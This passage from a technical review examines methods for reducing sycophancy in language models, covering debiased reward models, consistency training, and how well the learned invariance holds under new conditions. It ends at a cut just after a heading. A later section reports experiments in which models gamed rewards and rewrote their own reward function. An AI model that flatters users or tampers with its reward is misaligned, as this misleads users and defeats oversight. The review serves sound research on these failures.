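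EIT beats IRM on the trained cue by 3.8 points, or about 16 of the 432 test questions, and IRM beats EIT on authority cues by about eight questions. Chance could explain either difference. When the researchers repeated EIT with three random seeds, its robustness on the trained cue averaged 0.782, and no run reached 0.800. Using that average would cut EIT's lead over IRM to two points.

The groups were also poorly suited to the competing methods. The researchers put prompts with a cue in one environment and prompts without a cue in the other. The first environment therefore mixed right and wrong cues, so Group DRO could not give more weight to the cases where the cue was wrong. IRM could not compare cues of different reliability, because one of its environments had no cues. A fairer comparison would group examples by whether the cue was right when testing Group DRO, and use sources of different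 reliability when testing IRM.

Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that EIT needs no environment labels. But EIT's reward depends on whether each cue is correct, and Group DRO would need the same information to form the better groups. EIT's practical advantage is that the developer writes the cues and so already knows which are correct.

### What a balanced cue teaches about users

If a source is right half the time on two-option questions, its opinion multiplies the odds of either answer by 0.5/0.5 = 1, so using it cannot improve accuracy.

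A cue that is right half of the time is uninformative only when there are two options. With four equally likely options, the option it suggests is 50% likely to be correct and each of the others is 17% likely, so a model trained on such data should follow the cue whenever it is unsure. To be uninformative, the cue has to be right on a quarter of the questions, as happens when a developer picks the suggested option at random.

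Balanced data also remove any difference in reliability between sources. In EIT's training data, the claimed majority ranged from 50% to 100% of people, but it was right half the time whatever its size. Training therefore did not reward the model for giving near-unanimous agreement more weight than a narrow majority. The random opinions in Wei and colleagues' training data have the same drawback, which a developer could avoid by making some sources more accurate than others.

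In the example with 900 correct users and 100 mistaken ones, learning to ignore the user lowers average accuracy from 90% to 75%, yet a developer who looked only at worst-group accuracy would see an improvement. Developers should therefore measure accuracy on the natural mix of users as well as in each group.

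## Can the reward be made blind to agreement?

Balanced data and consistency training change the assistant directly, but most developers also train it against a reward model. If that model scores agreement highly, this training can bring the agreement back. Several groups have therefore tried to build reward models that ignore agreement, but they have mostly tested them on planted phrases such as "Yes, you are right", which are much easier to ignore than real agreement.

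### How a biased reward undoes earlier training

The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for RLHF shows how the drift happens and why a low starting level delays it without preventing it. Suppose invariance training has cut the share of responses that endorse a mistaken user's view to 1%, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point higher than every correction. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of endorsement by *e*<sup>β</sup>, where β is the strength of the optimization. The share rises to about 3% with β = 1 and to 60% with β = 5.

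The share of endorsements stays at 1% if the reward model scores endorsements and corrections alike, and falls below 1% if it favours corrections. A reward that is blind to agreement therefore preserves what earlier training achieved, but it must also favour correct answers to reduce the remaining agreement. A lot may remain, because the models that Yang and colleagues tested had learned most of their sycophancy before preference training.

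A better reward model can still help at several stages. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) note in *One Bias After Another* that developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses and to filter training data.

### A testable consequence of invariance

The independence condition that Veitch and colleagues derived from counterfactual invariance lets a developer test a reward model without matched pairs of responses. Write *S* for the score, *Z* for the unwanted feature and *L* for the label. The condition takes one of two forms, depending on what causes what:

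- If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review, an invariant score must be independent of *Z* among examples with the same label. In symbols, *S* ⊥ *Z* | *L*.
- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, an invariant score must be independent of *Z* in the data as a whole, or *S* ⊥ *Z*. This assumes that the link between *Z* and *L* comes from a common cause. If it comes from the way someone selected the examples, and *Z* has no real bearing on the label, the first form applies instead.

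Raters read a response before they judge it, so the second form seems to suit preference data. But a developer who picks the wrong form can penalise a reward model for being accurate, as one of the experiments below illustrates.

Both forms are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives an example with reviews that contain either "is" or "isn't". A positive review might say that the food "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing", and a negative one that it "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious". If "isn't" is equally common in both kinds of review, the word alone doesn't help predict the label. Yet replacing "is" with "isn't" reverses the meaning of any single review. Agreement works the same way. If users are right half the time, good responses open with "Yes" as often as bad ones do, but changing "Yes" to "No" in a correct response makes it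 wrong. A reward model can therefore pass the independence test even if its scores depend strongly on agreement in every individual case, as they sometimes should.

### A penalty on the difference between scores

*Beyond Reward Hacking* turns the condition into a training penalty. The developer sorts responses by the unwanted feature and compares the scores of the two groups using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). If *a* and *a*′ are scores of random responses with the feature, and *b* and *b*′ are scores of random responses without it, then

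MMD² = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)],

where *k* is a measure of similarity that is largest when two scores are equal. If scores are as similar across the groups as within them, the result is zero. With a suitable *k*, the MMD also detects differences that averages miss, such as one group scoring 0.5 every time and the other scoring 0 or 1 equally often. The reward model then minimises

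−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)) + λ · MMD,

averaged over the data, where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred response, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A developer can apply the penalty to the scores or to the internal representation behind them. For a feature with many values, such as length, the developer sorts responses into bins and compares every pair of bins.

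The researchers tried an *unconditional* version, which compares all responses with and without the feature, and a *conditional* one, which makes this comparison separately for preferred and rejected responses. For sycophancy, they used questions followed by "I think the answer is [correct answer] but I'm really not sure". They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They trained reward models on these pairs, then used each one to train a Llama-3 8B model by reinforcement learning.

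To measure sycophancy, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. With an ordinary reward model, this happened on 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced the share to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%.

The conditional version probably did better because of how the researchers planted the phrase. A perfect reward model that scores preferred responses 1 and rejected ones 0, and ignores the phrase, would produce these results in 100 pairs.

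| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses (score 1) | 80 | 20 |
| Rejected responses (score 0) | 20 | 80 |
| Average score | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The unconditional penalty counts the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 as bias, even though the model ignores the phrase. The conditional penalty finds no gap, because all preferred responses score the same and so do all rejected ones. The researchers placed the phrase according to the label, so the label caused the feature, and the conditional form is therefore the right one under Veitch's theorem.

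The conditional version isn't always better than the unconditional one. On film reviews where a topic such as acting correlated with a positive rating, the conditional version produced a less accurate final model than an ordinary reward model did, while the unconditional version produced a more accurate one. On restaurant reviews, both versions greatly improved accuracy.

The sycophancy result is weaker than it looks. The measure counts a prompt only if all 50 responses contain the phrase, so it leaves out a prompt where 49 of them do. If the model used the phrase equally often on every prompt, a result of 19.78% would mean that about 97% of its responses contained it. The rate probably varied between prompts, so the overall share could have been much lower, but the published figure isn't enough to determine it.

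The user was also right in every prompt, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a verbal habit, but not that the model became less likely to endorse false beliefs or that it kept endorsing true ones.

### Separating the unwanted part

Another approach splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the score from only one. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible in principle. The proof assumes that hidden factors generate each prompt and response, and that some of these factors are independent of the unwanted feature. If the feature varies enough and has a rich enough effect on the other factors, a model that fits the data can recover the independent factors as a group.

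The CARD method first trains a network to compress each text into two sets of numbers and reconstruct the text from them. A penalty keeps one set independent of the unwanted feature. The reward model then receives only that set as input.

Ng's team used a better test of sycophancy, with both correct and mistaken users. In training, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of prompts with a correct user and to the rejected response in 20% of prompts with a mistaken one. In testing, they lowered the 80% in steps to 10% and raised the 20% to match, so the phrase became a sign of a bad response. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy at any step. The second column comes from a similar test in which a shoe review's topic (colour or size) correlated with its rating.

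| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Review topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| MMD penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD was the only trained model to do clearly better than chance in both tests, even though the researchers used the best-performing weight for the MMD penalty. Its accuracy also stayed within five points of a reward model trained on data without the phrase. Where CARD's accuracy was lowest, that other model scored no more than about 68%, so neither was good at judging answers. Both were small networks built on BERT. A reward model that often can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can't reliably favour agreement only when the user is right. The researchers didn't use these reward models to train an assistant, so the effect on its behaviour is unknown.

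The theory is also hard to apply to real users. It counts a factor as unbiased only if that factor is independent of the unwanted feature. When users are usually right, agreeing responses are usually correct, so correctness isn't independent of agreement and would count as part of the bias. The planted phrase was also linked to correctness, but CARD kept some ability to recognise correct answers, so the method may tolerate some violation of the independence assumption.

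Ng and colleagues also proved a result for cases where the developer can't name the unwanted feature. The method compares several raters and keeps only the factors that all of them rely on. This would remove a quirk that some raters lack. But if every rater likes agreement, the method can't distinguish that preference from a real standard of quality.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also splits the representation, but doesn't require the developer to name the feature. The reward depends on one part. A second network is trained to predict raters' preferences from the other part, and the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. This should move everything relevant to quality into the first part.

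Its sycophancy test used the prefix "Sure, here is the response:", which the researchers added to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In testing, they added it to both kinds equally often. Compared with a reward model trained on unaltered data, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate on the same kind of dialogue, and the factored one was 1.7 points less accurate. This is good evidence of resistance to a stock phrase, but the prefix signals willingness to help, not agreement with an opinion, so the experiment provides little evidence about sycophancy as defined here.

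### Editing responses and adding ties

A developer can also leave the reward model's design alone and change how it uses its training data. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit the preferred response in each pair to remove surface features, such as headings, repetition or an overly confident tone, while keeping its content. They then check how much the edits change the reward model's *margin*, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Pairs with unstable margins get less weight in training. If no edit reverses the preference, the weight is

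*w* = max(0.1, 1 − average change in the margin).

Suppose the margin is 1.0 and two edits change it to 0.9 and 0.6. The average change is 0.25, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.75. If the edits instead change the margin to 0.2 and 0.1, the average change is 0.85 and the weight is 0.15. An edit that makes the rejected response score higher than the chosen one lowers the weight further.

The method raised accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy fell from 69.0% to 66.4%, while updating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%.

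Liu and colleagues tested length, formatting, verbosity and tone, not agreement with users' opinions. Their rules do replace flattering phrases with neutral ones, but the method relies on edits that preserve the response's meaning. Unlike deleting "Great point!", deleting the endorsement of a false claim changes the answer.

*Tie training* adds pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted feature, and marks either one as preferred with equal probability. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, studied it for DPO, which gives every response an implicit reward. If *m* is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two tied responses, the average loss on the tie is

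−½[log σ(*m*) + log σ(−*m*)].

This is smallest when *m* = 0, so training pushes the two rewards together. The push is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), which is 0.76 when *m* = 2 and only 0.10 when *m* = 0.2. Ties that the model already scores almost equally therefore barely change it. Collecting more ordinary comparisons doesn't help either, because they contain the same misleading correlation.

Moya and colleagues suggest training first without ties, then keeping only the ties with the largest differences in implicit reward. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with two artificial tasks, choosing between hotels and choosing the safer of two responses. In training, irrelevant hotel details predicted the right choice in the first task and the number of emojis predicted it in the second. They reversed these links for testing. With 500 selected ties, the model was 92.1% accurate on the hotel task and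 68.4% on the safety task, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 random ties.

Sycophancy motivates this work, but the experiments don't test it. Ties could still help with part of the problem. A developer could tie a response that says "You're right that Canberra is the capital" with one that says only "Canberra is the capital", which would teach the model not to prefer agreeable wording. On a contested political question, a tie could consist of two equally good responses, one leaning towards the user's view and the other away from it. But a response that corrects a mistake is better than one that endorses it, so a developer must not treat them as a tie. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties from natural data.

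### Removing a direction inside the reward model

In an earlier attempt to reduce sycophancy directly, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to find markers of sycophancy inside a reward model. Responses that produced these markers were penalised. Optimising for the adjusted reward reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open models.

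Fein and colleagues tested a related correction on five reward models, including some of the best available. They averaged the internal state over responses with an unwanted feature and over responses without it, and took the direction *p* from one average to the other, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from every internal state *h* before the model calculated its score:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.

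This correction reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, without significantly lowering accuracy on a general test. It did not reliably reduce sycophancy, measured as agreement with an answer the user had suggested. The researchers suggest that the correction is unreliable for such biases because the unwanted feature is entangled with signs of quality and with other unwanted features, so removing one direction may only redirect the bias.

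The two results are compatible because Papadatos and Freedman penalised a marker and looked at the resulting responses, while Fein and colleagues deleted a direction and looked at the scores. But Fein and colleagues' later work, which used newer reward models, casts doubt on whether sycophancy usually has a single, removable direction.

An older reward model scored long answers higher. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove this bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A reward model corrected too strongly for agreement could similarly end up rewarding answers for contradicting the user.

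### Why real agreement is harder

A planted phrase is always the same string of words, and a developer can delete it without changing the answer. Real agreement often has no fixed phrase to delete. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes responses that build arguments around the user's beliefs and leave out evidence against them, without saying that the user is right. A reward model could ignore every agreeable phrase and still favour these responses. To apply the MMD penalty or CARD to them, a developer would first need a reliable way to label which responses agree with the user.

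Agreeing with the user is also often correct, which causes problems even for the conditional penalty. In the planted tests, the preferred response was always the correct one, but in real data the label is a rater's choice, which agreement can influence.

Suppose raters compare two responses to each of 1,000 questions. One response agrees with the user, the other disagrees, and exactly one is correct. The user is right on 800 questions, and raters choose the correct response on all of them. On the other 200, they choose the correct response 120 times and the one that agrees with the user 80 times.

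| | Agreeing responses | Share correct | Disagreeing responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 880 | 91% | 120 | 100% |
| Rejected | 120 | 0% | 880 | 9% |

A reward model that tracked the truth perfectly would give disagreeing responses higher average scores in both rows, because raters hold them to a higher standard. The conditional penalty would treat this nine-percentage-point gap as bias and raise the scores of agreeing responses relative to disagreeing ones. The unconditional penalty would distort the scores far more, since agreeing responses are correct 80% of the time overall and disagreeing ones 20%.

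The developer could avoid both problems by comparing responses that are equally correct instead of equally preferred, but would then need to know the correct answers. With those, the developer could also relabel the 80 pairs in which raters chose the mistake, which would remove the raters' bias from the data. But the agreeing response would still be the better one in 80% of pairs, so a reward model that can't identify the correct answer could still learn to rely on agreement.

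## Does the learned invariance hold under new conditions?

Developers usually train for invariance on a narrow sample of opinions, often one kind of suggestion attached to exam questions. Small models trained this way resist similar suggestions even when the questions and wording are new. Their resistance weakens, and sometimes disappears, when the suggestion comes later in the prompt or takes another form.

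"Generalization" can refer to several shifts between training and testing. A test may use new questions, word the same kind of opinion differently, or move the opinion to a new position in the prompt. It may use another type of cue, or a correct cue when most training cues were wrong. The opinion may also appear in a later turn of a conversation, or the developer may fine-tune the model again before testing it.

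Published results are easy to misread without distinguishing new questions from new suggestion templates. In Gautam and colleagues' tests of AttCT on held-out questions, a suggestion raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that matched it by 18.3 percentage points before training and by only 0.5 points afterwards. Gupta and colleagues point out that the suggestions in these tests followed the training templates. When they trained the same model on data without those exact templates, a suggestion raised the share by 6.2 points.

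### Four methods under the same test

The most systematic evidence comes from work by Gupta and colleagues. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four consistency methods: BCT, which copies the clean response; ACT and AttCT, which match internal states and attention; and RMCT, which matches how often the model gives the suggested answer. All four used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, which was right for 239 of them. The models answered with a letter and no reasoning.

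The test set had 1,703 items, each pairing one of 465 new questions with one type of cue. Besides the trained cue, there were five new types:

- an answer planted in the assistant's own earlier turn
- a distracting fact about one option
- an argument for one option
- worked examples that include the test question with a wrong answer
- worked examples in which a small square marks the answer

The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them. The table shows harmful-cue following, averaged over three training runs for each method.

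| | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method reduced the effect of the trained cue but had less effect on new cues. BCT left Llama's average unchanged, but the model followed planted earlier answers less often (58.0%, down from 75.1%) and arguments for wrong answers more often (74.3%, up from 50.9%). Learning to disregard a bare suggestion apparently did not make it better at judging arguments.

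A preference for the answer D inflates RMCT's results on Gemma. After training, the model answered D on 54% of clean questions, and a model that strongly prefers one letter will seem to resist cues for the others. When the researchers gave the original model a similar preference and compared the RMCT model with it, RMCT's advantage over BCT on new cues almost vanished. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead.

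Some of what looks like learned invariance after BCT can come from fine-tuning a model on its own answers. In a control experiment, both models were trained on the same clean answers without any added cue. On Gemma, this alone produced about two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue. Llama followed the cue slightly more often after this training.

### Position matters more than wording

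To separate the effects of wording and position, Gupta and colleagues added suggestions to 400 test questions in six wordings at four positions. The table shows the share of the original harmful-cue following that each method removed. A negative number means the model followed wrong suggestions more often after training than before.

| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
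|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

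Training helps least when the user's opinion is in a position where the model was already most likely to follow it. Before training, Gemma followed 49.3% of wrong suggestions placed before the question and 87.8% of those at the end of the prompt. Llama followed 38.1% and 63.8%. A user who asks a question and then adds "I think it's B" puts the opinion in one of the positions where training helps least.

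The greater strength of late suggestions doesn't explain the whole difference. Among suggestions that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

This may be partly because an opinion can affect only the text after it. An opinion at the end of the prompt acts through the last few words, and training with opinions placed early in the prompt may leave that mechanism almost unchanged.

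The invariance held much better under new wording. Three of the six wordings never appeared in training. When these were placed before the options, most methods reduced their effect about as much as that of the familiar wordings, and BCT on Llama reduced it more. This was a mild test, because the training set already contained 51 templates for suggesting an answer.

Varying the cue's position in training helps. When the researchers placed each BCT training cue at random in one of the four positions, the reduction in how often Gemma followed wrong suggestions at the end of the prompt rose from 18.0% to 93.2%. Llama went from following these suggestions more often to following them 55.4% less often, but its reduction for suggestions before the question fell from 72.0% to 38.3%.

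Training details can matter as much as the method. Another version of BCT calculated the loss only on the model's response, left out the ordinary instruction data, and used a learning rate ten times higher. It was tested only on Gemma, where it removed 85.2% of the effect of cues at the end of the prompt, even though every training cue came at the start. Gemma's accuracy on a standard exam fell from 59.6% to 53.6%.

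### Right suggestions lose influence too

None of the four methods was selective. The clearest test used questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, both before and after training. One prompt suggested the correct answer, and another suggested a wrong answer that the model had not chosen on its own. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training when the suggestion came before the options.

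| Method | Gemma, right suggestion | Gemma, wrong suggestion | Llama, right suggestion | Llama, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Across all four positions, helpful-cue following fell by 1.10 to 1.36 times as many percentage points as harmful-cue following, except with BCT on Llama, which barely reduced harmful-cue following. A selective method would have a ratio of 0.5 or less. This comparison was exploratory, but the researchers had predicted that all the methods would lower helpful-cue following in every run, and they all did.

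A model can satisfy the training objective by ignoring the suggestion, and little in the training data favored doing otherwise. Only a fifth of the suggestions were correct, and even those often disagreed with BCT's training target, which is the model's own answer to the prompt without the suggestion.

Gupta and colleagues therefore tried two versions of BCT whose targets depended on the suggestion. *Bayes-BCT* treats the user as a source with reliability *r*. If the model gives answer *a* a probability *p*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) on the clean prompt, and there are *K* options, the new target is *a* with a probability proportional to

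*p*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) × *r* if the user suggested *a*, and *p*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) × (1 − *r*)/(*K* − 1) otherwise.

Suppose the model gives A 60%, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. If a user with reliability 0.8 suggests B, the target becomes B with 75% probability. The other version, *gold-gated BCT*, uses the correct answers. It keeps the model's clean answer when that answer is right, replaces a wrong answer with the suggestion when the suggestion is right, and drops the remaining examples.

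| Training on Gemma | Fall in helpful-cue following | Fall in harmful-cue following | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 38.4 points | 30.4 points | 1.26 |
| Bayes-BCT (*r* = 0.8) | 27.6 points | 19.1 points | 1.45 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 24.3 points | 22.9 points | 1.06 |

Both versions mostly weakened the whole effect. On Llama, neither clearly reduced how often the model followed harmful cues. These are limited tests of whether a model can learn to be selective, because right and wrong suggestions looked alike and the model could distinguish them only through partial knowledge of the answer. Bayes-BCT also assigned a reliability of 0.8 to suggestions that were right only a fifth of the time.

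### The original mechanism remains

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues had earlier identified a small circuit of attention heads in which some heads attend to the suggested letter and others carry much of its effect on the answer. To test whether the trained models still used this circuit, Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of its heads on a cued prompt with their output on the prompt without the cue.

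This replacement corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, compared with 82% for the original Gemma and 65% for the original Llama. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Most of the remaining errors came from new cue types, where the old mechanism could be expected to survive because training had done little. But the replacement also corrected 72–97% of the remaining errors caused by the trained cue, although some of these counts were very small.

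For ACT and AttCT, most of the change seems to happen before the circuit. The researchers copied attention weights from the trained models into the original models, one block of layers at a time. Copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49–73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. Training therefore seems to weaken the signal that reaches the circuit, which could explain why a cue in another position or form still reaches it.

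### Does the invariance survive further training?

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each model for another 125 steps on ordinary instructions unrelated to opinions. All the models then followed the trained cue more often, including those without consistency training. Gemma's rate rose from 49.0% to 58.9% without consistency training and from 11.6% to 18.5% with BCT. Llama's rose from 55.5% to 69.9% without it and from 4.2% to 19.2% with RMCT.

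Most of the increase therefore seems to be a general effect of the fine-tuning, and the trained models kept most of their advantage. After the researchers subtracted the original model's increase, they could not clearly distinguish any further loss from variation between runs. Resistance to new cues was less durable. On Gemma, even after this subtraction, ACT lost 42% of its improvement on new cues and AttCT lost 50%.

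This round of training was short and harmless, and its data came from the same file as BCT's instruction data. Later stages of real post-training may be less benign. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that DPO can pass on a teacher model's tendency to agree even when the training data are neutral. Removing opinions from later training data is therefore not enough to protect invariance, and developers should test for it again after each stage.

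The comparison also covers only two small models, one trained cue and single-letter answers. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering. When the researchers repeated the original RMCT experiment with reasoning, they found a much smaller improvement than in the original, so their RMCT results may not match what its designers would obtain. Each method also kept its own training settings, which makes the rankings less certain than the patterns the four methods share.

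### Later turns in a conversation

A model that resists an opinion in the opening prompt may not resist a later objection. Yao and colleagues found that models acquire the two kinds of resistance at different points in training. The best direct evidence is Chua and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5, where BCT made the model much less likely to give in to "Are you sure?", but the user objected only once.

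Longer conversations reveal failures that a single reply can't. *FIGS* (2026) tests models over five user turns and finds that only 6% of sycophantic failures occur in the first reply, compared with 20% if they were spread evenly. More than half occur in the last two replies. Adding an instruction to answer factually to the system prompt cut the number of failures from about 1,400 to about 270, but the remaining failures were just as concentrated late in the conversation.

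How well a model resists sustained pressure may depend on what its earlier training covered. *SPINE* (2026) suggests that models are better at resisting pressure to endorse stereotypes because safety training penalises endorsing them. It notes that no equivalent objective trains a model to defend a correct fact against a persistent user.

A developer could train on later turns directly, but would have to avoid rewarding stubbornness. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses five-turn conversations in which the model picks from fixed answers at every turn. In its debate test, a model succeeds by repeating its first-turn answer, even if it ignores a good argument to change it. The paper doesn't measure the effect on open-ended replies.

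Reductions in deference from directly changing a model's weights have carried over to several kinds of pressure. When Shapira and colleagues removed the 1,000 weights that most supported deference, the model deferred less on a dataset they hadn't used to select the weights and when users appealed to what they wanted to be true. It also deferred less when users objected to an answer, but this is weaker evidence because the examples used to select the weights included some such conversations. The effects of steering vectors carried over less reliably.

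### Real histories and stored memories

A user's opinion may be scattered through weeks of earlier messages or stored in a memory profile rather than stated in the current question, so there is no single sentence for the methods above to add or remove. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 students who used a chatbot for two weeks. On average, each student made 90 queries and accumulated about 34,000 tokens of history.

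The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each conflict, the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The researchers compared responses generated with no history, with the student's real conversations, with a memory profile distilled from those conversations, and with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length.

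Memory profiles had the largest effect. Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a sycophantic response 30% of the time, and a profile raised this by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Profiles had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Real conversations raised Llama's rate by 25 points, but unrelated conversations also raised it by 15, so part of the effect can come from a long prompt, whatever it contains. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the response, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the stored facts and the instruction.

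The pattern was different for political explanations, where each student rated how closely a model's description of a possible government policy matched their own views. Adding the student's history made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model had inferred the student's views accurately. This is closer to following an unstated opinion, because the match depended on what the model could infer from the history.

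Jain and colleagues tested ordinary released models, so their results show what invariance training would need to cover but not whether it works. Hiding all of a user's personal history from the model would be too crude, because some of it is relevant. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a model with stored memories ignores, limits, updates or uses them as each case requires.

### Requests for reassurance

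Users can also press for agreement without stating a new opinion. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tests nine open models on the same social situations in eight framings, such as a confident one, a distressed one, and one that asks for reassurance. Its sensitivity score is the share of pairs of framings in which one response is sycophantic and the other is not. If two of the eight framings produce a sycophantic response, 2 × 6 = 12 of the 28 pairs differ, and the score is 0.43.

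Asking for reassurance made models 22.4 percentage points more likely to agree with a user's unsupported assumption and 15.3 points more likely to say a user was not at fault when Reddit readers had blamed them. With two paraphrases of the request, the average increases were 19.8 and 14.2 points. The kind of request seems to matter more than its exact words, so a training set that only paraphrases "I think the answer is B" would leave out an important source of pressure. But none of these models had been trained for invariance. Also, a model that is equally sycophantic with or without the request would score zero on sensitivity.

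### Does less sycophancy mean less reward tampering?

Some researchers have asked whether training against sycophancy also prevents worse behaviour, such as *reward tampering*, in which a model changes the process that scores it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main test, a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues. Denison's team trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward, beginning with sycophancy. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, although they had never been trained to do so.

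Retraining the models not to game the reward didn't eliminate tampering. But tampering occurred in fewer than 1% of trials, and Uuk and colleagues point out that the artificial sequence of tasks may not resemble ordinary training. The experiment is evidence against relying on sycophancy training to prevent tampering, but it doesn't measure how often tampering would happen in practice.

Later work suggests that sycophancy is only loosely connected to other misbehaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic and found that other measures of misalignment rose by less than five percentage points. In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training reduced reward hacking but often increased sycophancy. Different kinds of sycophancy can also change independently. According to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a model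 that agrees less with users' mistakes may still flatter them too much.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms that learning to hack rewards can make a model misbehave more widely, and finds that training on tasks that are harder to exploit reduces this wider misbehavior.

### The evidence for each shift

| What changes after training | Best evidence | Did invariance hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Gupta and colleagues: with the trained cue first, all four methods removed 80–100% of its harmful effect | Yes |
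| Wording | Gupta and colleagues: before the options, new wordings lost about as much influence as familiar ones | Yes, for similar suggestions |
| Position in the prompt | Gupta and colleagues: after the options, ACT and AttCT removed at most 13% | Mostly not, though RMCT on Llama kept much of its effect and varied training positions helped |
| Type of cue | Gupta and colleagues: average results on five new types | Weakly, and not at all for BCT on Llama |
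| Right instead of wrong suggestions | Gupta and colleagues: both lost about the same influence | Yes, at the cost of useful suggestions |
| Later turns | Chua and colleagues: BCT weakened the effect of "Are you sure?" | Partly, for a single objection |
| Real histories and memories | Jain and colleagues: memory profiles increased agreement in three of five ordinary models | Not tested after invariance training |
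| Requests for reassurance | Huang and colleagues: such requests increased agreement in ordinary models | Not tested after invariance training |
| Further fine-tuning | Gupta and colleagues: 125 steps on ordinary instructions | Mostly for the trained cue, less for new ones |
| Reward tampering instead of sycophancy | Denison and colleagues, as reviewed by Uuk and colleagues | No, retraining did not eliminate tampering |

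## Can a model learn to ignore only unsupported opinions?

The four consistency methods that Gupta and colleagues compared reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of incorrect ones. Other researchers have trained models to resist some challenges and accept others. This has worked best when the model had information it could use to tell them apart, such as its own knowledge of the answer or a stated figure for how often the source is right.

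### What resistance training leaves out

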